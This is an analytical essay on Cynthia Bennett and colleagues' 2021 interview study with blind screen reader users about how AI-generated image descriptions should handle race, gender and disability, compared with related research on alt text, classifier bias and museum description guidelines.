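# Cynthia L. Bennett on AI-generated image descriptions of race, gender and disability

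## Image descriptions and the 2021 interview study

A screen reader is software that turns what is on a screen into speech or Braille. Blind people and people with low vision control it by keyboard or, on a phone, by touch. It can convey a photograph only by reading out words that a person or a program has attached to the image, which are called an image description or alt text. The term "alt text" comes from the "alt" attribute, which was added to HTML, the language of web pages, in 1995 and at first served people whose browsers showed no pictures. *It’s almost like they’re trying to hide it* (Gleason, Carrington and colleagues, 2019) reports that the HTML specification did not mention visually impaired readers until late 1997.

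Anyone describing a picture of a person posted online has to decide whether to mention that the person is Black, a woman or blind, and consider how a describer would know. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) put these questions to 25 screen reader users who were people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The researchers also asked whether software should write such descriptions at all.

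### Missing descriptions and the turn to software

Most images on social media had no description when the study began. Gleason and colleagues collected 9.2 million public tweets over five days in June 2018. About 1.09 million of them contained an image, and 1,144 of those, or 0.1%, had a description. (This figure is now old, and is often dated 2019, when the paper came out.) Twitter had offered descriptions since 2016, but the feature was off by default and users had to turn it on in an accessibility menu. Only three of the 50 most-followed accounts had ever used it. Blind users came across descriptions somewhat more often, presumably because they followed people who knew about the problem. On the reconstructed timelines of 94 blind users, an average of 4.6% of tweets with photos had a description.

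The same researchers interviewed 20 sighted people who had written descriptions on Twitter. Twelve meant to describe every image they posted, but they forgot, were in a hurry or did not know what to write. The wider sample of human users described about half of their images, and 83% of those descriptions were rated good or great. People who look for an accessibility setting are not typical users, but among them, missing descriptions seem to have had more to do with forgetting and a badly placed menu than with a lack of skill. This affected readers too, since 24 of the 25 people whom Bennett and colleagues interviewed often skipped images that had no description.

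Automation was meant to supply missing image descriptions without anyone having to remember to write them. Early systems at Facebook and Instagram only ran object recognition on each uploaded image and attached tags for what it detected. Gleason, Pavel and colleagues (2019), in *Twitter A11y*, built a browser extension that automatically read the text in screenshots and sent other photos to paid human describers. Its automatic steps alone raised the share of images with descriptions on 50 blind users' timelines from 2.6% to 25.6%.

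In *How Computers See Gender*, Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019) examined commercial labelling services that returned a list of words for each photo. Some services also gave a probability score for each word. One IBM result gave "woman" 0.813, "person" 0.806 and "young lady (heroine)" 0.504. The services scored each label separately, so a single photo could be labelled "person", "boy", "daughter" and "son".

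Vision-language models, which take an image and a written request and answer in text, replaced lists of tags with paragraphs. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, gave ten small open models 500 photographs and the instruction "Describe the image." The models' average answer lengths ranged from about 64 to 109 words, with some answers cut short by a length cap. The answers were mostly fluent, but between 23% and 58% of them mentioned at least one object that was not in the picture. These models are well behind the best commercial ones, so their error rates are weak evidence of how leading products perform today. The shift from tags to paragraphs is general, though, and it affects how people are described. Tags can identify someone simply as "person", but a paragraph has to keep referring to them, which in English usually means choosing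 a noun and a pronoun.

The 2021 study came before that change. Its participants knew automated image descriptions from Facebook, the iPhone's photo library and Seeing AI, a Microsoft app that describes images and sometimes guesses a person's age and gender.

### Bennett and the gap in the guidelines

Bennett is blind and studies accessibility. On the podcast Radical AI she recalled an early job at the University of Washington, helping to run user tests whose designers had planned for blind participants but not for a blind researcher. The test phone sometimes crashed, and a blind person could not turn its screen reader back on, so she had to leave the room and find a sighted colleague before the session could continue.

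She earned her doctorate at the same university in 2020 and was a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University when the image description paper appeared. Another podcast interview, The Good Robot's *AI, Disability, and Accessibility with Cynthia Bennett*, also introduces her as a researcher at Apple. She is now a Staff Research Scientist at Google, according to her profile at the University of Washington's information school. Her co-authors on the image description paper included Cole Gleason and Jeffrey Bigham, who had worked on the Twitter count, and Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, who had worked on the audit of gender labels.

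The paper starts from a gap in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the standard reference for making websites usable by disabled people. The guidelines advise describers to convey the most important information in an image that the surrounding text does not already give, but they don't cover when or how to describe a person's appearance. Some popular guides advised sometimes mentioning race, gender and disability, provided the person pictured had chosen to share them, but the describer, who is often sighted, still had to judge when to do so. Screen reader users also disagreed. In an earlier study that Bennett and colleagues cite, some wanted to know a person's race every time, some only when the image concerned social justice, and some doubted that a describer could judge race accurately at all.

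### Why these 25 people

Bennett told Radical AI that the project grew out of frustration in the summer of 2019, when she kept hearing two separate conversations about AI. In one, researchers warned that AI systems misclassified people by race and gender and contributed to surveillance. In the other, people in her own field saw AI as a promising fix for missing image descriptions. She wanted to talk to people who could gain a great deal from automated descriptions but whom the technology was known to misclassify.

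The best-known evidence for the second half of that is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist determined each person's skin type. The programs got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong between 20.8% and 34.7% of the time, while the worst error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Overall accuracy, at 88% to 94%, hid this difference. The portraits were posed and fairly evenly lit, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on less controlled photographs, which are what most people post.

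Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker ran a similar test on Instagram photos that people had tagged with their own gender. On average, the four services they tested correctly classified 98.3% of women, 87.3% of trans women and 70.5% of trans men. They misclassified every non-binary person because they had only two gender labels.

The 2018 percentages from *Gender Shades* are out of date, but the concern behind them still has support. The companies it named later cut their error gaps substantially, according to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). However, Atabuzzaman and Thomas report near-zero accuracy on underrepresented racial groups among diffusion models, a newer kind of vision-language model that fills in many words at once instead of writing from left to right. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) found that small vision-language models changed their answers to questions about a person,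 such as whether the person looks polite, according to skin tone. All these tests asked the software direct questions, so they don't measure how often a system asked only for a description would volunteer someone's race or gender and get it wrong.

### How the interviews worked

All 25 participants were adults who used a screen reader for most computer tasks and browsed social media at least several times a week. Seventeen were people of colour, 11 were not cisgender (their gender differed from the one assigned at birth), and three were both. Fourteen were totally blind. Seventeen had visual memories of what people look like, and ten had disabilities besides blindness. All but one were between 20 and 42 years old.

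Bennett recruited participants through her own contacts, mainly leaders of activist groups for blind people of colour and blind LGBTQ+ people. She did this partly for reasons of trust. Some participants had told only certain people about their gender, and a direct conversation let them raise concerns before agreeing to take part.

Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and moved through five topics:

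1. the participant's own race, gender and disabilities, and any experience of being misrepresented;
2. their use of social media and of images on it;
3. when they disclose their own appearance and when they want to know other people's;
4. the words they would want a describer to use about them, whether a friend or a stranger;
5. AI-generated descriptions.

Bennett transcribed the recordings and analysed them thematically. She first sorted the quotations into the five topics, then looked for patterns that the questions had not anticipated. The team discussed the emerging themes until they agreed. The paper gives the number of participants behind many of its findings. When a number comes from open conversation, participants who were not counted may not have brought the matter up.

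The interviewer first asked about participants' experience with automated descriptions, then asked for good and bad reactions to the idea of AI describing people's appearance. The interviewer raised bias, with *Gender Shades* as an example, only if it had not already come up. Finally, all participants weighed the benefit of more descriptions against the risk of wrong ones. The order of topics matters most for this last one, because bias had come up in every interview by then.

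The interviewers did not mention AI bias at first, and 15 of the 25 participants raised it themselves. That number deserves some weight, but these people were not entirely unprompted, because they had agreed to an interview about race, gender and disability and had begun it by recalling times when others got them wrong. The final opinions are harder to interpret, because by then every participant had bias in mind and ten had just heard about it from the interviewer. No comparison group gave its opinion without that prompt. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that raising bias makes the protocol more subjective. They defend the choice because participants arrived knowing very different amounts about AI bias, and the early enthusiasm of many could easily have seemed to confirm the views of researchers who already favoured a technical fix. That defence seems reasonable if the aim is considered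 judgement, but the study can't show what the same people would have said without the prompt.

### Being misrepresented

The opening topic, misrepresentation by others, explains much of the caution that came later. Nineteen participants knew that others had misrepresented them, and 13 of those said it had harmed them significantly, in the past or at the time of the interview. Nine of the 11 non-binary or transgender participants reported significant harm, compared with four of the 17 people of colour.

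Those two fractions are slightly inconsistent. Three people belonged to both groups, and the figures add up to 13 only if the paper counted each of them once, apparently under gender. Four of the 14 cisgender people of colour is probably the fairer comparison, though the gap is wide either way.

Non-binary and transgender participants usually described being misgendered. One, whom the paper calls Aqua, had spent a lot of time teaching people how to write image descriptions and then found others using descriptions to misgender them. Participants of colour usually described people guessing their race wrongly, often other blind people judging by voice. People regularly told Sophie, who is Indian, that she talked "like a white girl". Another participant had taken a new name rooted in their culture, hoping that people on the phone would stop assuming they were white. Few participants told stories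 about disability, although Bennett and colleagues note that other research documents many.

The question covered life in general, so the 13 cannot all be counted as people harmed by software or image descriptions. Some did have such stories about Seeing AI. Creo, who is neither a man nor a woman, had tried the app on their own face. It described them once as a 35-year-old woman and another time as a 50-year-old man, which they found both funny and frustrating.

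### Limits of the sample and the questions

Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting through activist circles brought in people who were proud of their identities, comfortable discussing them, and probably better informed about AI bias than most screen reader users. They call the group a convenience sample. The "nine of 11" figure therefore can't be generalized to blind non-binary and transgender people at large.

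The study covered many groups, so it also had little depth on any one of them. The sample included three trans men, one trans woman and two Indian participants, and the authors describe their account of each community as surface-level. Participants mostly knew image descriptions from social media, where they wrote them for friends. But many of the places where they wanted to learn about appearance, such as films and shopping sites, depend on professional describers, whom the study did not interview.

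Many of the questions were also hypothetical. Participants rarely described their own race, gender or disability in the images they posted, and most automated descriptions at the time conveyed none of the three. Participants therefore mostly had to imagine such descriptions when giving opinions on how software should describe a person. Bennett and colleagues recommend that later studies have people try prototypes and observe their reactions.

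## Deciding when to mention appearance and which words to use

Bennett and colleagues asked when a description should mention someone's appearance and which words it should use. Their participants agreed much more about the words than about when to mention appearance.

### When readers want to know

When identity was the topic of conversation, 19 of the 25 participants wanted to know what people looked like. The topic could be explicit, as in a discussion of racism, or implied, as in one about policing or housing. Blue, a Black DeafBlind man, once disagreed online with a Black activist, who told him he was acting like a typical man talking to someone presenting as a woman. Blue had not known the activist's gender. Several participants read discussions involving identity but didn't join in because they feared making this kind of mistake.

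Participants also wanted help "reading a room", which means working out who is present, how openly to talk and who might have had similar experiences. Sophie learned that a coworker was a Black woman only when the coworker mentioned earning less than a man. Sophie, who is Indian, thought they might have had that kind of conversation sooner if she had known.

Others wanted to know who appears in films, advertisements and online shops. Sasqya, whose hair is wavy and frizzy, trusts a hair product less if it is aimed at people with different hair, and she can't easily tell who it is aimed at without a description of the model. The paper's list gives 13 participants for media and 12 for reading a room, while its running text reverses the numbers, but the difference is too small to matter much.

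Finally, ten participants wanted appearance information when they were looking for a particular perspective. Kai wanted to buy something from a Black-owned business and had to search several blogs and websites to find out that the owner was a Black woman, which a sighted shopper might have learned from a photo.

In all four contexts, appearance matters because of something the reader is trying to do. Eleven participants held the broader view that the information should be available whenever a reader wants it. Tracey argued that sighted people get clues from a photo, and that leaving those clues out encourages the idea that blind people don't need them or don't make judgements based on them. On this view, appearance doesn't have to be relevant to be described, because sighted people don't have to justify looking at it.

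Earlier interviews support the idea that the setting matters. In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?* (2020), the study whose participants split three ways over race, Stangl, Morris and Gurari asked 28 blind and low-vision people what they wanted described in seven kinds of source, from news sites to e-books. At least one participant wanted to know gender in five of the seven, and the same was true of race. One wanted to know whether a company's board members were "a bunch of white guys". Eye colour and tattoos came up only for dating sites, which none of the participants had ever visited. Stangl and colleagues chose to record the range of wishes without counting how many people shared each one, so their results can't show how common any wish is.

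### What people write about themselves

When participants described their own photos, they mentioned their activities and clothes more often than their race, gender and disability. Twenty-two of the 25 posted photos at least monthly, and 21 of those described them. Twenty regularly mentioned what they were doing, and 20 mentioned their clothes. Only three made a habit of stating their race, gender and disability, and they did so only now and then. Aqua reminded friends of these details every few photos, since a given picture might be meant to show something else, such as a new bracelet.

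The audience seems to explain much of this apparent double standard. All 22 assumed that most of their viewers already knew them, and Kimsan said her friends mostly knew what she looked like. Of the 19 who did not describe their appearance, 11 said they would consider it for a public post, and 16 would consider it if they were speaking about their race, gender or disability. These answers are guesses about their own future behaviour, so they deserve less weight than their current habits.

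The figure of three also understates how much people conveyed. Seventeen regularly mentioned a white cane, guide dog or other access technology, which indicates a disability to most readers without naming it.

### Overemphasis and pressure to disclose

Several participants worried about including appearance in every description. A sighted viewer may barely register someone's race while looking at what they are doing, but a screen reader reads out race whenever the description mentions it. Sophie thought a describer's choice of emphasis could bias readers. Marvelette feared that always describing appearance would embolden racism, transphobia and ableism among blind people, though she did not think blind people should be kept from having this information.

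Yvonne worried that if describing appearance became the norm, people from minorities who are pictured might feel pressured to share more about themselves than they wanted to. She thought this unfair because the information matters so much due to prejudice they did not create.

Offering longer descriptions on request would ease the first of these worries. The Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York offers a short description by default and a longer one for visitors who want it. But this would not address Yvonne's concern, because someone still has to supply the longer version.

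Mott, Tang and Cutrell (2023), in *Accessibility of Profile Pictures*, came closer to observing real reactions. They built a website of fictional profiles and asked 16 screen reader users to imagine hiring someone, networking, and meeting people on a video game forum. Each profile picture had four descriptions:

- the person's name alone;
- a brief version with gender, hair colour and eye colour;
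- a detailed version that added race, clothing, pose and sometimes background;
- the detailed version in the first person, read aloud by a voice actor of the same race and gender.

Fourteen of the 16 participants preferred the last two styles. One liked hearing that a job candidate used a wheelchair, because an employer could then think about accommodations before the candidate had to ask. However, everyone heard the styles in the same order, from least to most information, and the descriptions that mentioned race always mentioned clothes and surroundings too. The result is good evidence that people want detailed descriptions of profile pictures, but weak evidence that they want race in particular. One participant who enjoyed the detailed style would have left race out, because mentioning it left room for discrimination. Another wondered whether a woman with a gender-neutral name would want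 her gender left out of a job profile.

Mott and colleagues also asked seven sighted employees of a technology company to describe their own profile pictures. Six had photos of themselves and one had a picture of a bovine. In their first descriptions, four mentioned their gender and three mentioned their race or ethnicity. After hearing the sample descriptions, all six with photos of themselves mentioned both. One first described herself as "young, and lively, looking to go above and beyond" and later described her ethnicity, age, hair, eyes and striped top.

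The researchers attribute the first drafts to misconceptions about what blind readers want, which may be right. But these writers had just seen samples that included race and gender, and people tend to copy the format they are shown. The change in their descriptions probably reflects the samples more than what the writers were comfortable disclosing. One writer had been pregnant in an old profile picture, though it hardly showed. She said she would not want a description on LinkedIn to mention a pregnancy, in case it put employers off.

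### The person's own terms, or what is visible

Participants in the 2021 study wanted others to describe them in the words they used for themselves. They thought a describer should ask the person pictured if possible, but could instead use the gender listed on that person's social media profile. The same goes for word order, since some people prefer "disabled person" and others "person with a disability".

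Other sources also favour using people's own descriptions of themselves. Open Oregon, an open-textbook programme, uses "Black woman" and "South Asian woman" in one description because the people in the photo had described themselves that way. In theatre, where describers narrate a performance for blind audience members, *Erasure or over-exposure?* proposes having performers describe themselves instead of leaving this to the describer.

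Often the describer cannot ask, or the person does not want every part of their identity disclosed. For these cases 24 of the 25 participants preferred appearance language, meaning words for visible detail, to identity language, meaning words that assign a race, gender or disability. Taylor and Aqua, who ran Facebook groups that help people write descriptions, recommended these substitutions:

| To avoid assuming | Describe |
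|---|---|
| Race | Approximate skin tone and hairstyle |
| Gender | Clothing, accessories and hairstyle |
| Disability | Access technology, such as a cane or wheelchair |

Bennett and colleagues give the example of a photo of Leila walking down a neighbourhood street with one hand in a pocket and the other on a cane. Leila has a short mohawk and wears a face mask, glasses, a jacket, shorts and tennis shoes. If the describer knows how Leila identifies, the description opens with "A Black, disabled, non-binary person", in Leila's preferred order. If not, the opening might become "a person with darker skin", and the rest stays the same. For friends, the name "Leila" may be enough. If the photo promotes something like a film or music, the description may give both the name and the identity or appearance phrase, so that a reader who has never heard of Leila still learns who is represented.

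Replacing identity terms with visible details works better for some terms than others here. The cane still suggests a disability, and "darker skin" gives a rough idea of race, though it is unclear whose skin is the comparison. No visible detail conveys "non-binary", and neither does the pronoun "they", because describers also use it for anyone whose gender they don't know.

A few non-binary and transgender participants also objected to descriptions that only list clothes, because they wanted the recognition of having their gender described correctly. Some participants of colour worried that sorting people into "light" and "dark" feeds colourism, which is prejudice based on skin shade. Hoang found skin tone useful but ambiguous, and asked of "medium skin tone", "If you don't have color perception, what does that mean?" Eight of the 25 participants had no visual memories of what people look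 like. For such readers, "Black" may well be more informative than a shade, because its social meaning doesn't depend on having seen colour.

Two participants rejected the approach more directly. They argued that a sighted describer who has already formed a view of someone's race or gender should share it, because anything else withholds information from blind readers. This is a serious point about fairness, but they treat the describer's guess as information about the person pictured, and the guess may be wrong. A describer could write "appears to be a woman", which at least shows that it is a guess, but this would still be unwelcome to someone who is regularly misgendered.

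### Whether visible detail is neutral

Appearance language is attractive partly because it seems to leave out the describer's opinions. In *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021) give a good defence of it and the best objection to it.

Their defence is that it respects both the person pictured and the reader. The person pictured can still define their own identity or leave it undefined. The reader gets details to judge from and can choose whether to judge, as a sighted person can. A reader's guess is also private, but a label that a platform attaches to a photo may be visible to the person it describes and to others.

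The objection is that someone still chooses the details. Sighted people draw on many subtle cues, often without being able to list them. A short description gives only a few obvious ones, so readers infer too much from each one. If the description contains only "person" and "red nail polish", readers are likely to take the nail polish as a sign of gender. Details also interact, so "long hair" may suggest something different once "guitar" is added.

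Hanley and colleagues go further and question whether visible detail can be separated from social categories. If everyone in a society had similar skin, people there might have no words for skin tone. Skin tone counts as an observable feature worth reporting because people already use it to sort one another.

The argument persuades me that appearance language is not neutral, but I find it a weaker reason to go back to labels.

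A describer who wrongly writes "woman" gives the reader false information that the reader usually can't check, whereas "red nail polish" is accurate, though the reader may draw a false conclusion from it. The objection is strongest against describers who have already guessed someone's gender and choose details that will convey their guess. Reporting the same kinds of detail for everyone would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

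### Where museums draw the line

Hanley and colleagues compare the rules that the Cooper Hewitt and the Museum of Contemporary Art (MCA) in Chicago have written for human describers. Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, says that they describe skin colour and not ethnicity, because describers can see skin colour but have to infer ethnicity.

The written guidelines are less strict. Both museums start from "light-skinned" and "dark-skinned", and the Cooper Hewitt also recommends the graded skin tone terms used for emoji. But the Cooper Hewitt allows "black" and "white" where skin tone is "obvious", and reserves terms such as "Asian" for cases where ethnicity is known and verified. It thus treats "black" and "white" as visible facts but "Asian" as an identity, which illustrates how social categories shape what people regard as observable.

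On gender, both museums default to "person". The MCA allows describers to name a gender if it is "clearly evident and verifiable", while the Cooper Hewitt allows it if the gender is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". The "or" lets a describer name a gender from presentation alone, and the Cooper Hewitt's sample descriptions use gender throughout. One exception describes a person in a halter top and another pushing long hair over a shoulder without giving either a gender, though many readers will probably guess.

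The Cooper Hewitt also asks writers to describe physical disabilities, although its examples mention a wheelchair and never use the word "disabled". The MCA guidelines don't cover disability. For well-known people, the Cooper Hewitt asks for both a name and a physical description, so its text for a portrait of Michelle Obama includes her skin tone. That matches the publicity version of Leila's description.

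### When there is nobody to ask

The best source of identity language is the preference of the person described, but fictional characters can't state one. In *That's in the eye of the beholder*, Edwards and colleagues (2021) worked with 25 disabled people, nine of whom used screen readers, on descriptions of nine illustrated disabled characters. The researchers revised the wording between sessions in response to comments.

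Participants often judged how important a detail was by the purpose of the picture. One thought gender was unnecessary in describing a young skateboarder with a prosthetic hand, because the point was that amputees do what everybody else does. Another would mention vitiligo, a condition that causes patches of skin to lose colour, at the start of the description if the picture was in an article about vitiligo, but further down if the article was about a trip.

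Appearance language can also fail to convey disability. One participant objected to replacing "a service dog" with "a dog wearing a harness", since plenty of ordinary dogs wear harnesses. The new phrase was accurate but left out the dog's role. Much less meaning is lost when a description mentions a visible cane or wheelchair.

### The case for naming race

In *The case for describing race in alternative text attributes* (2022), Tolu Adegbite, a Black product designer, argues that leaving race out is also a problem because readers tend to assume an undescribed person is white. She quotes Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer who is used to hearing blind people say they had thought she was white. Girma asks describers not to skip race.

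Adegbite's main example is the photo of Elizabeth Eckford, one of nine Black students who enrolled at an all-white school in Little Rock, Arkansas, after the courts had ruled against segregation. Readers can tell what is going on from a description of a Black woman walking ahead of a white crowd while another woman screams behind her, but not if the description leaves out race.

This isn't much of a challenge to the 2021 participants, because Eckford's race is a matter of public record and the subject of the picture, so their approach would also name it. A stranger in an ordinary photo is a harder case, because Adegbite would still describe race and most of the participants would describe skin tone. Describing skin tone can address her worry about white as the default, but only if describers mention it for white people too. Her own version of the Eckford description likewise identifies the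 crowd as white.

### Evidence from people using AI descriptions

More recently, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Visual Perception*, interviewed 14 blind and low-vision users of Be My AI, a tool that describes photos using OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The tool named people's gender, age and ethnicity, and users valued the detail, although three reported errors about gender. One user would have preferred "a woman with grey hair" to "an older woman". That wording replaces a judgement about age with a visible feature but keeps "woman", so even this user did not want every term limited to visible features.

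These users seem more relaxed about identity language than the 2021 participants, but this could be because the samples differ. Xie and colleagues, Mott and colleagues and Stangl and colleagues all list only men and women among their participants, whereas Bennett and colleagues sought out people whose gender or race others often get wrong. The other three studies are a better guide to what blind readers in general like to hear, though they offer much less evidence of how a wrong label harms the person pictured.

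## Deciding whether software should write the description

The participants advised describers to ask people how they want to be described, or to keep to what is visible. Most images online have nobody to describe them, so Bennett and colleagues ended each interview by asking whether software should write the descriptions.

### What participants knew from use

Participants generally did not trust AI-generated descriptions and said they would ask a human if an image mattered. They still used the software to read text in pictures, to judge whether a photo was worth more effort, or for fun. Hoang found that a few automatic clues sometimes made him explore a thread he would otherwise have skipped. Taylor called such descriptions a "teaser" because they revealed that something was missing but not what was going on.

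Reactions to Seeing AI's guesses about age and gender varied. Kimsan, a cisgender woman, let her child and friends play with the app, and the girls got excited when it guessed an age of 16. Emmett was frustrated that such apps got integral parts of a person's identity wrong and tended to recognise only two genders. The guesses hurt several participants, mainly non-binary and transgender people.

The 15 participants who raised AI bias unprompted cited police misuse of AI, unequal medical triage, software that ranks minority job applicants lower, and cameras tuned for lighter skin. They were judging automated descriptions partly by the record of other technology, which seems reasonable because few systems described people's appearance at the time.

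### Six, nine and ten

Most participants were excited that AI might let them learn more about people's appearance, and thought it was worth developing for this. They disagreed when the interviewer asked them to weigh better access against the risk of misrepresentation. Six still favoured releasing AI descriptions of appearance. Nine wanted companies to withhold them for now but hoped they would release them later. Ten doubted that such descriptions were appropriate at all, given the discrimination in society.

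The paper confusingly describes the nine twice. It first mentions nine people who suggested design changes that might ease their concerns and who remained hopeful. Later it describes "another subset" of nine who opposed release now but still hoped for it in future. These are almost certainly the same nine people, because the two descriptions don't conflict and the counts would otherwise add up to 34 instead of 25.

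The ten objected to AI's record of harming people like them, to the companies that run it, and to the fixed categories it relies on, but not to AI in itself.

### The argument for release

The case for releasing the software starts with the shortage of image descriptions. Nearly all participants often skipped undescribed images, and finding out what was in one took effort. Eight had asked the poster for a description in a comment, and six had uploaded a photo to a service such as Seeing AI. Four said the number of undescribed images harmed their mental health, because they had often told friends that descriptions helped them and felt ignored. Parker favoured "something rather than nothing", even if the software got some people's identities wrong. The six who supported release hoped that developers would address bias as the technology improved.

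This argument supports automated descriptions in general better than it supports guesses about identity. "A person throws a ball for a dog" already gives a blind reader some information without mentioning race or gender. Adding those details requires a further argument, such as Tracey's view that blind readers should get the same clues as sighted people. Yet Tracey dreaded having software supply those clues.

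### The arguments against release

One reason the nine gave for wanting to wait was that people who already face discrimination would get more of it from a tool meant to help. Tracey imagined uploading photos to Facebook and having to correct the gender every time. A trans person may post a photo partly to show that they are trans, and a wrong label would defeat that purpose.

They also worried about how biased descriptions would affect blind readers. If the AI description is a reader's only source, the reader has no easy way to check it and little reason to try. Yvonne thought biased descriptions would compound the anti-Black messages she was already seeing on Facebook. Participants' own distrust of AI may not protect them. Bennett and colleagues point to earlier research in which screen reader users trusted automated descriptions more than they should have. *Designing Tools for High-Quality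 Alt Text Authoring* (Mack, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) adds that readers in that research often tried to rationalise captions that were odd and wrong.

Some participants objected that releasing a feature despite known harms, on the grounds that it was for access, would send the message that companies hold technology for disabled people to a lower ethical standard. Sincere said she forms her first picture of a photo from the AI description, so if a sighted person later corrects it, she has to unlearn that picture and keeps comparing it with the correction. This is plausible, though the interviews can't show how long a false first impression lasts.

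The ten doubters went further. Taylor argued that identity can't be broken down into discrete units, and that two people who look the same may differ in gender, race and disability. This is true, but it applies equally to a sighted stranger writing a description, although a human can ask or notice that they are guessing. Hoang worried that companies would collect descriptions of people's appearance and exploit them in ways nobody could see. More accurate descriptions would not resolve that objection, and might make the data more useful to those companies.

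### The conditions participants set

Twenty-four of the 25 said AI descriptions would be more respectful if they used appearance language. Twenty-four also said the descriptions would be ethical only if people could control how they are described and opt in or out of being analysed. Each group must include at least nine of the ten doubters, so support for these conditions was not limited to the nine who were hopeful.

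Participants suggested that a social media platform could, with permission, use the pronouns from someone's profile, and that screen reader users could choose how much information they hear. Blue wanted to choose the contexts in which appearance came up. People who had not disclosed their gender publicly wanted to decide who could read which description.

An opt-out is hard to build because software must identify a bystander before it can apply their refusal, and identifying them from the photo means analysing the person who refused. Platforms could rely on users to tag the people in their photos, but this would miss anyone without an account.

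Participants also wanted companies to be accountable, particularly by showing how they had evaluated a feature's effects. Rico wanted to know that a diverse group was working on the feature. The paper doesn't give the number of people who shared this concern.

### The authors' recommendation

Bennett and colleagues recommend against deploying AI descriptions of people's appearance for now, because they think the risks are too poorly understood and too hard to reduce. They would rather use automation to help human describers. A tool could suggest what to include and which words to use, prompt describers to say what they actually know about the person pictured, and help them contact that person. It could also link to a public profile where the person has described themselves, though an old profile may mislead because people's identities change.

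They also ask companies to commit publicly not to release such technology until the communities it affects have helped shape and evaluate it. They compare releasing a harmful access feature and promising to fix it later to a practice disabled users often complain about, in which companies release inaccessible products and promise to add accessibility later.

Their reasoning is partly about consent, since a blind reader with no other source of descriptions can't easily refuse a harmful one and may come to depend on it. Several participants conceded that more descriptions might be worthwhile even if they caused harm, which Bennett and colleagues attribute to how scarce descriptions are. Speaking to The Good Robot, Bennett also doubted that people are really collaborating with an AI system if getting access means accepting that it may exploit their data or misidentify them.

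This is a good reason not to treat heavy use of a tool as evidence that its users find it harmless. It doesn't show that they would be better off without the tool, because the lack of alternatives also makes withholding it more harmful. The consent problem is arguably worse for the person pictured, who may get nothing from the description and never learn that it exists.

### Whether the interviews support it

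Nineteen of the 25 participants opposed or doubted release at the time, so the advice to wait matches the majority view. But 15 were open to release then or later, and most had started out enthusiastic. Someone who wanted to build the feature could cite the same interviews to support going ahead once certain conditions were met. Fewer participants might also have opposed or doubted release if the interviews had not covered AI bias first.

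The recommendation is also broader than the strongest evidence for it. The most painful stories were about gender labels, and nearly everyone thought appearance language would be more respectful. The interviews therefore give stronger support for stopping software from assigning a race or gender than for stopping it from mentioning curly hair or a white cane. But appearance language would not resolve the objections about consent and data, so the authors still have some reason to include it in the recommendation.

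Their argument doesn't depend on a majority, because they hold that a benefit to most users should not simply outweigh harm to users who are marginalised in several ways. The principle is defensible, but the six who favoured release were themselves blind and were people of colour, non-binary or transgender, so waiting protects some members of these groups by overriding the wishes of others.

In her interview with The Good Robot, Bennett said participants "overwhelmingly" thought that automatically generated descriptions should not describe race and gender. This is fair if she meant race and gender labels, since 24 of 25 preferred appearance language, although calling that language more respectful is weaker than rejecting labels. She also said that automating descriptions of appearance didn't seem appropriate to participants "right now". That matches the views of 19 participants, but she didn't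 mention that nine of them hoped for a later release or that the other six wanted one already.

### An earlier argument about fairness

Bennett and Os Keyes had set out much of this reasoning in their paper *What is the Point of Fairness?* (2019), which the magazine *Interactions* published in 2020. They write that a system is usually considered fair if it gives the same result for similar cases that differ only in disability, and that the usual remedy for unfairness is more representative data. They argue that this approach leaves out questions of justice, such as who holds power over whom and whether anyone should build the system at all.

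One of their two examples is software that diagnoses autism from a child's face and behaviour. More varied training data might help it recognise autistic girls, but the software would still give doctors more authority over patients and attach a label that can expose a child to harmful treatment.

The other example is computer vision for blind people. Bennett and Keyes note that object recognition works less well on objects from poor or non-Western homes, which better data could fix. But even an accurate system could make surveillance technology easier to defend, because its makers could point to the blind people it helps, and anyone who objected might be shamed. They also contrast computer vision with a white cane, which leaves the user to interpret what it touches. Computer vision instead gives the user a judgement made by an expensive commercial product that people tend to believe.

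The contrast with a cane is less persuasive for image descriptions, because a reader also relies on someone else's judgement when a human writes them. The point about surveillance applies better, and it helps explain why Bennett and her 2021 co-authors did not think greater accuracy would be enough. It also means Bennett was already sceptical of the technology before the interviews. That is a reason to distinguish what participants said from what she and her co-authors concluded, though it doesn't invalidate the findings.

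### Trying out the alternative

Mack and colleagues tested something close to the proposed alternative. They asked 12 sighted Microsoft employees to describe images from their own PowerPoint slides. Two new designs suggested what to include in a description, such as the subject, action and setting of a photograph. The researchers rated the descriptions on a four-point scale. The suggestions led to better descriptions for 12 of the 24 images, equally good ones for nine and worse ones for three.

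Giving people an automatic description to edit worked less well. The average rating was 2.96 when they started from a blank box and 2.38 when they started from the automatic text. Several treated the software's short sentence as the expected standard and wrote less. However, the order of the tasks may have exaggerated both this result and the one for suggestions. Participants always used the blank box first, so they may have put less effort into describing an image again, and they tried the suggestions after those rounds, when they had already practiced.

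One test photo showed a young person at a table with an espresso. All 12 participants mentioned gender in their first description, but they often left it out when they started from the automatic text, "A person sitting on a table". Mack and colleagues welcome this as a way to steer people away from assumptions. However, one participant's edited version still said "young female person" and kept the error about sitting on the table. Eight of 11 participants rated the automatic text acceptable, but all the screen reader users who judged it rejected it. Since both the omission of gender and the error carried over from the draft into some edited descriptions, a guess such as "woman" would presumably carry over too.

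Newer evidence is more favorable to AI assistance. *How University Disability Services Professionals Write Image Descriptions for HCI Figures* (2026) had 12 university disability staff describe figures from research papers with and without generative AI. The AI-assisted descriptions received better ratings overall, although the staff did little to evaluate or control what the AI produced. Checking matters more for a photo of a person, because the describer may not know that a fluent draft has the gender wrong. Neither experiment tested the central part of the 2021 proposal, which is to ask describers how they know someone's identity and help them find out.

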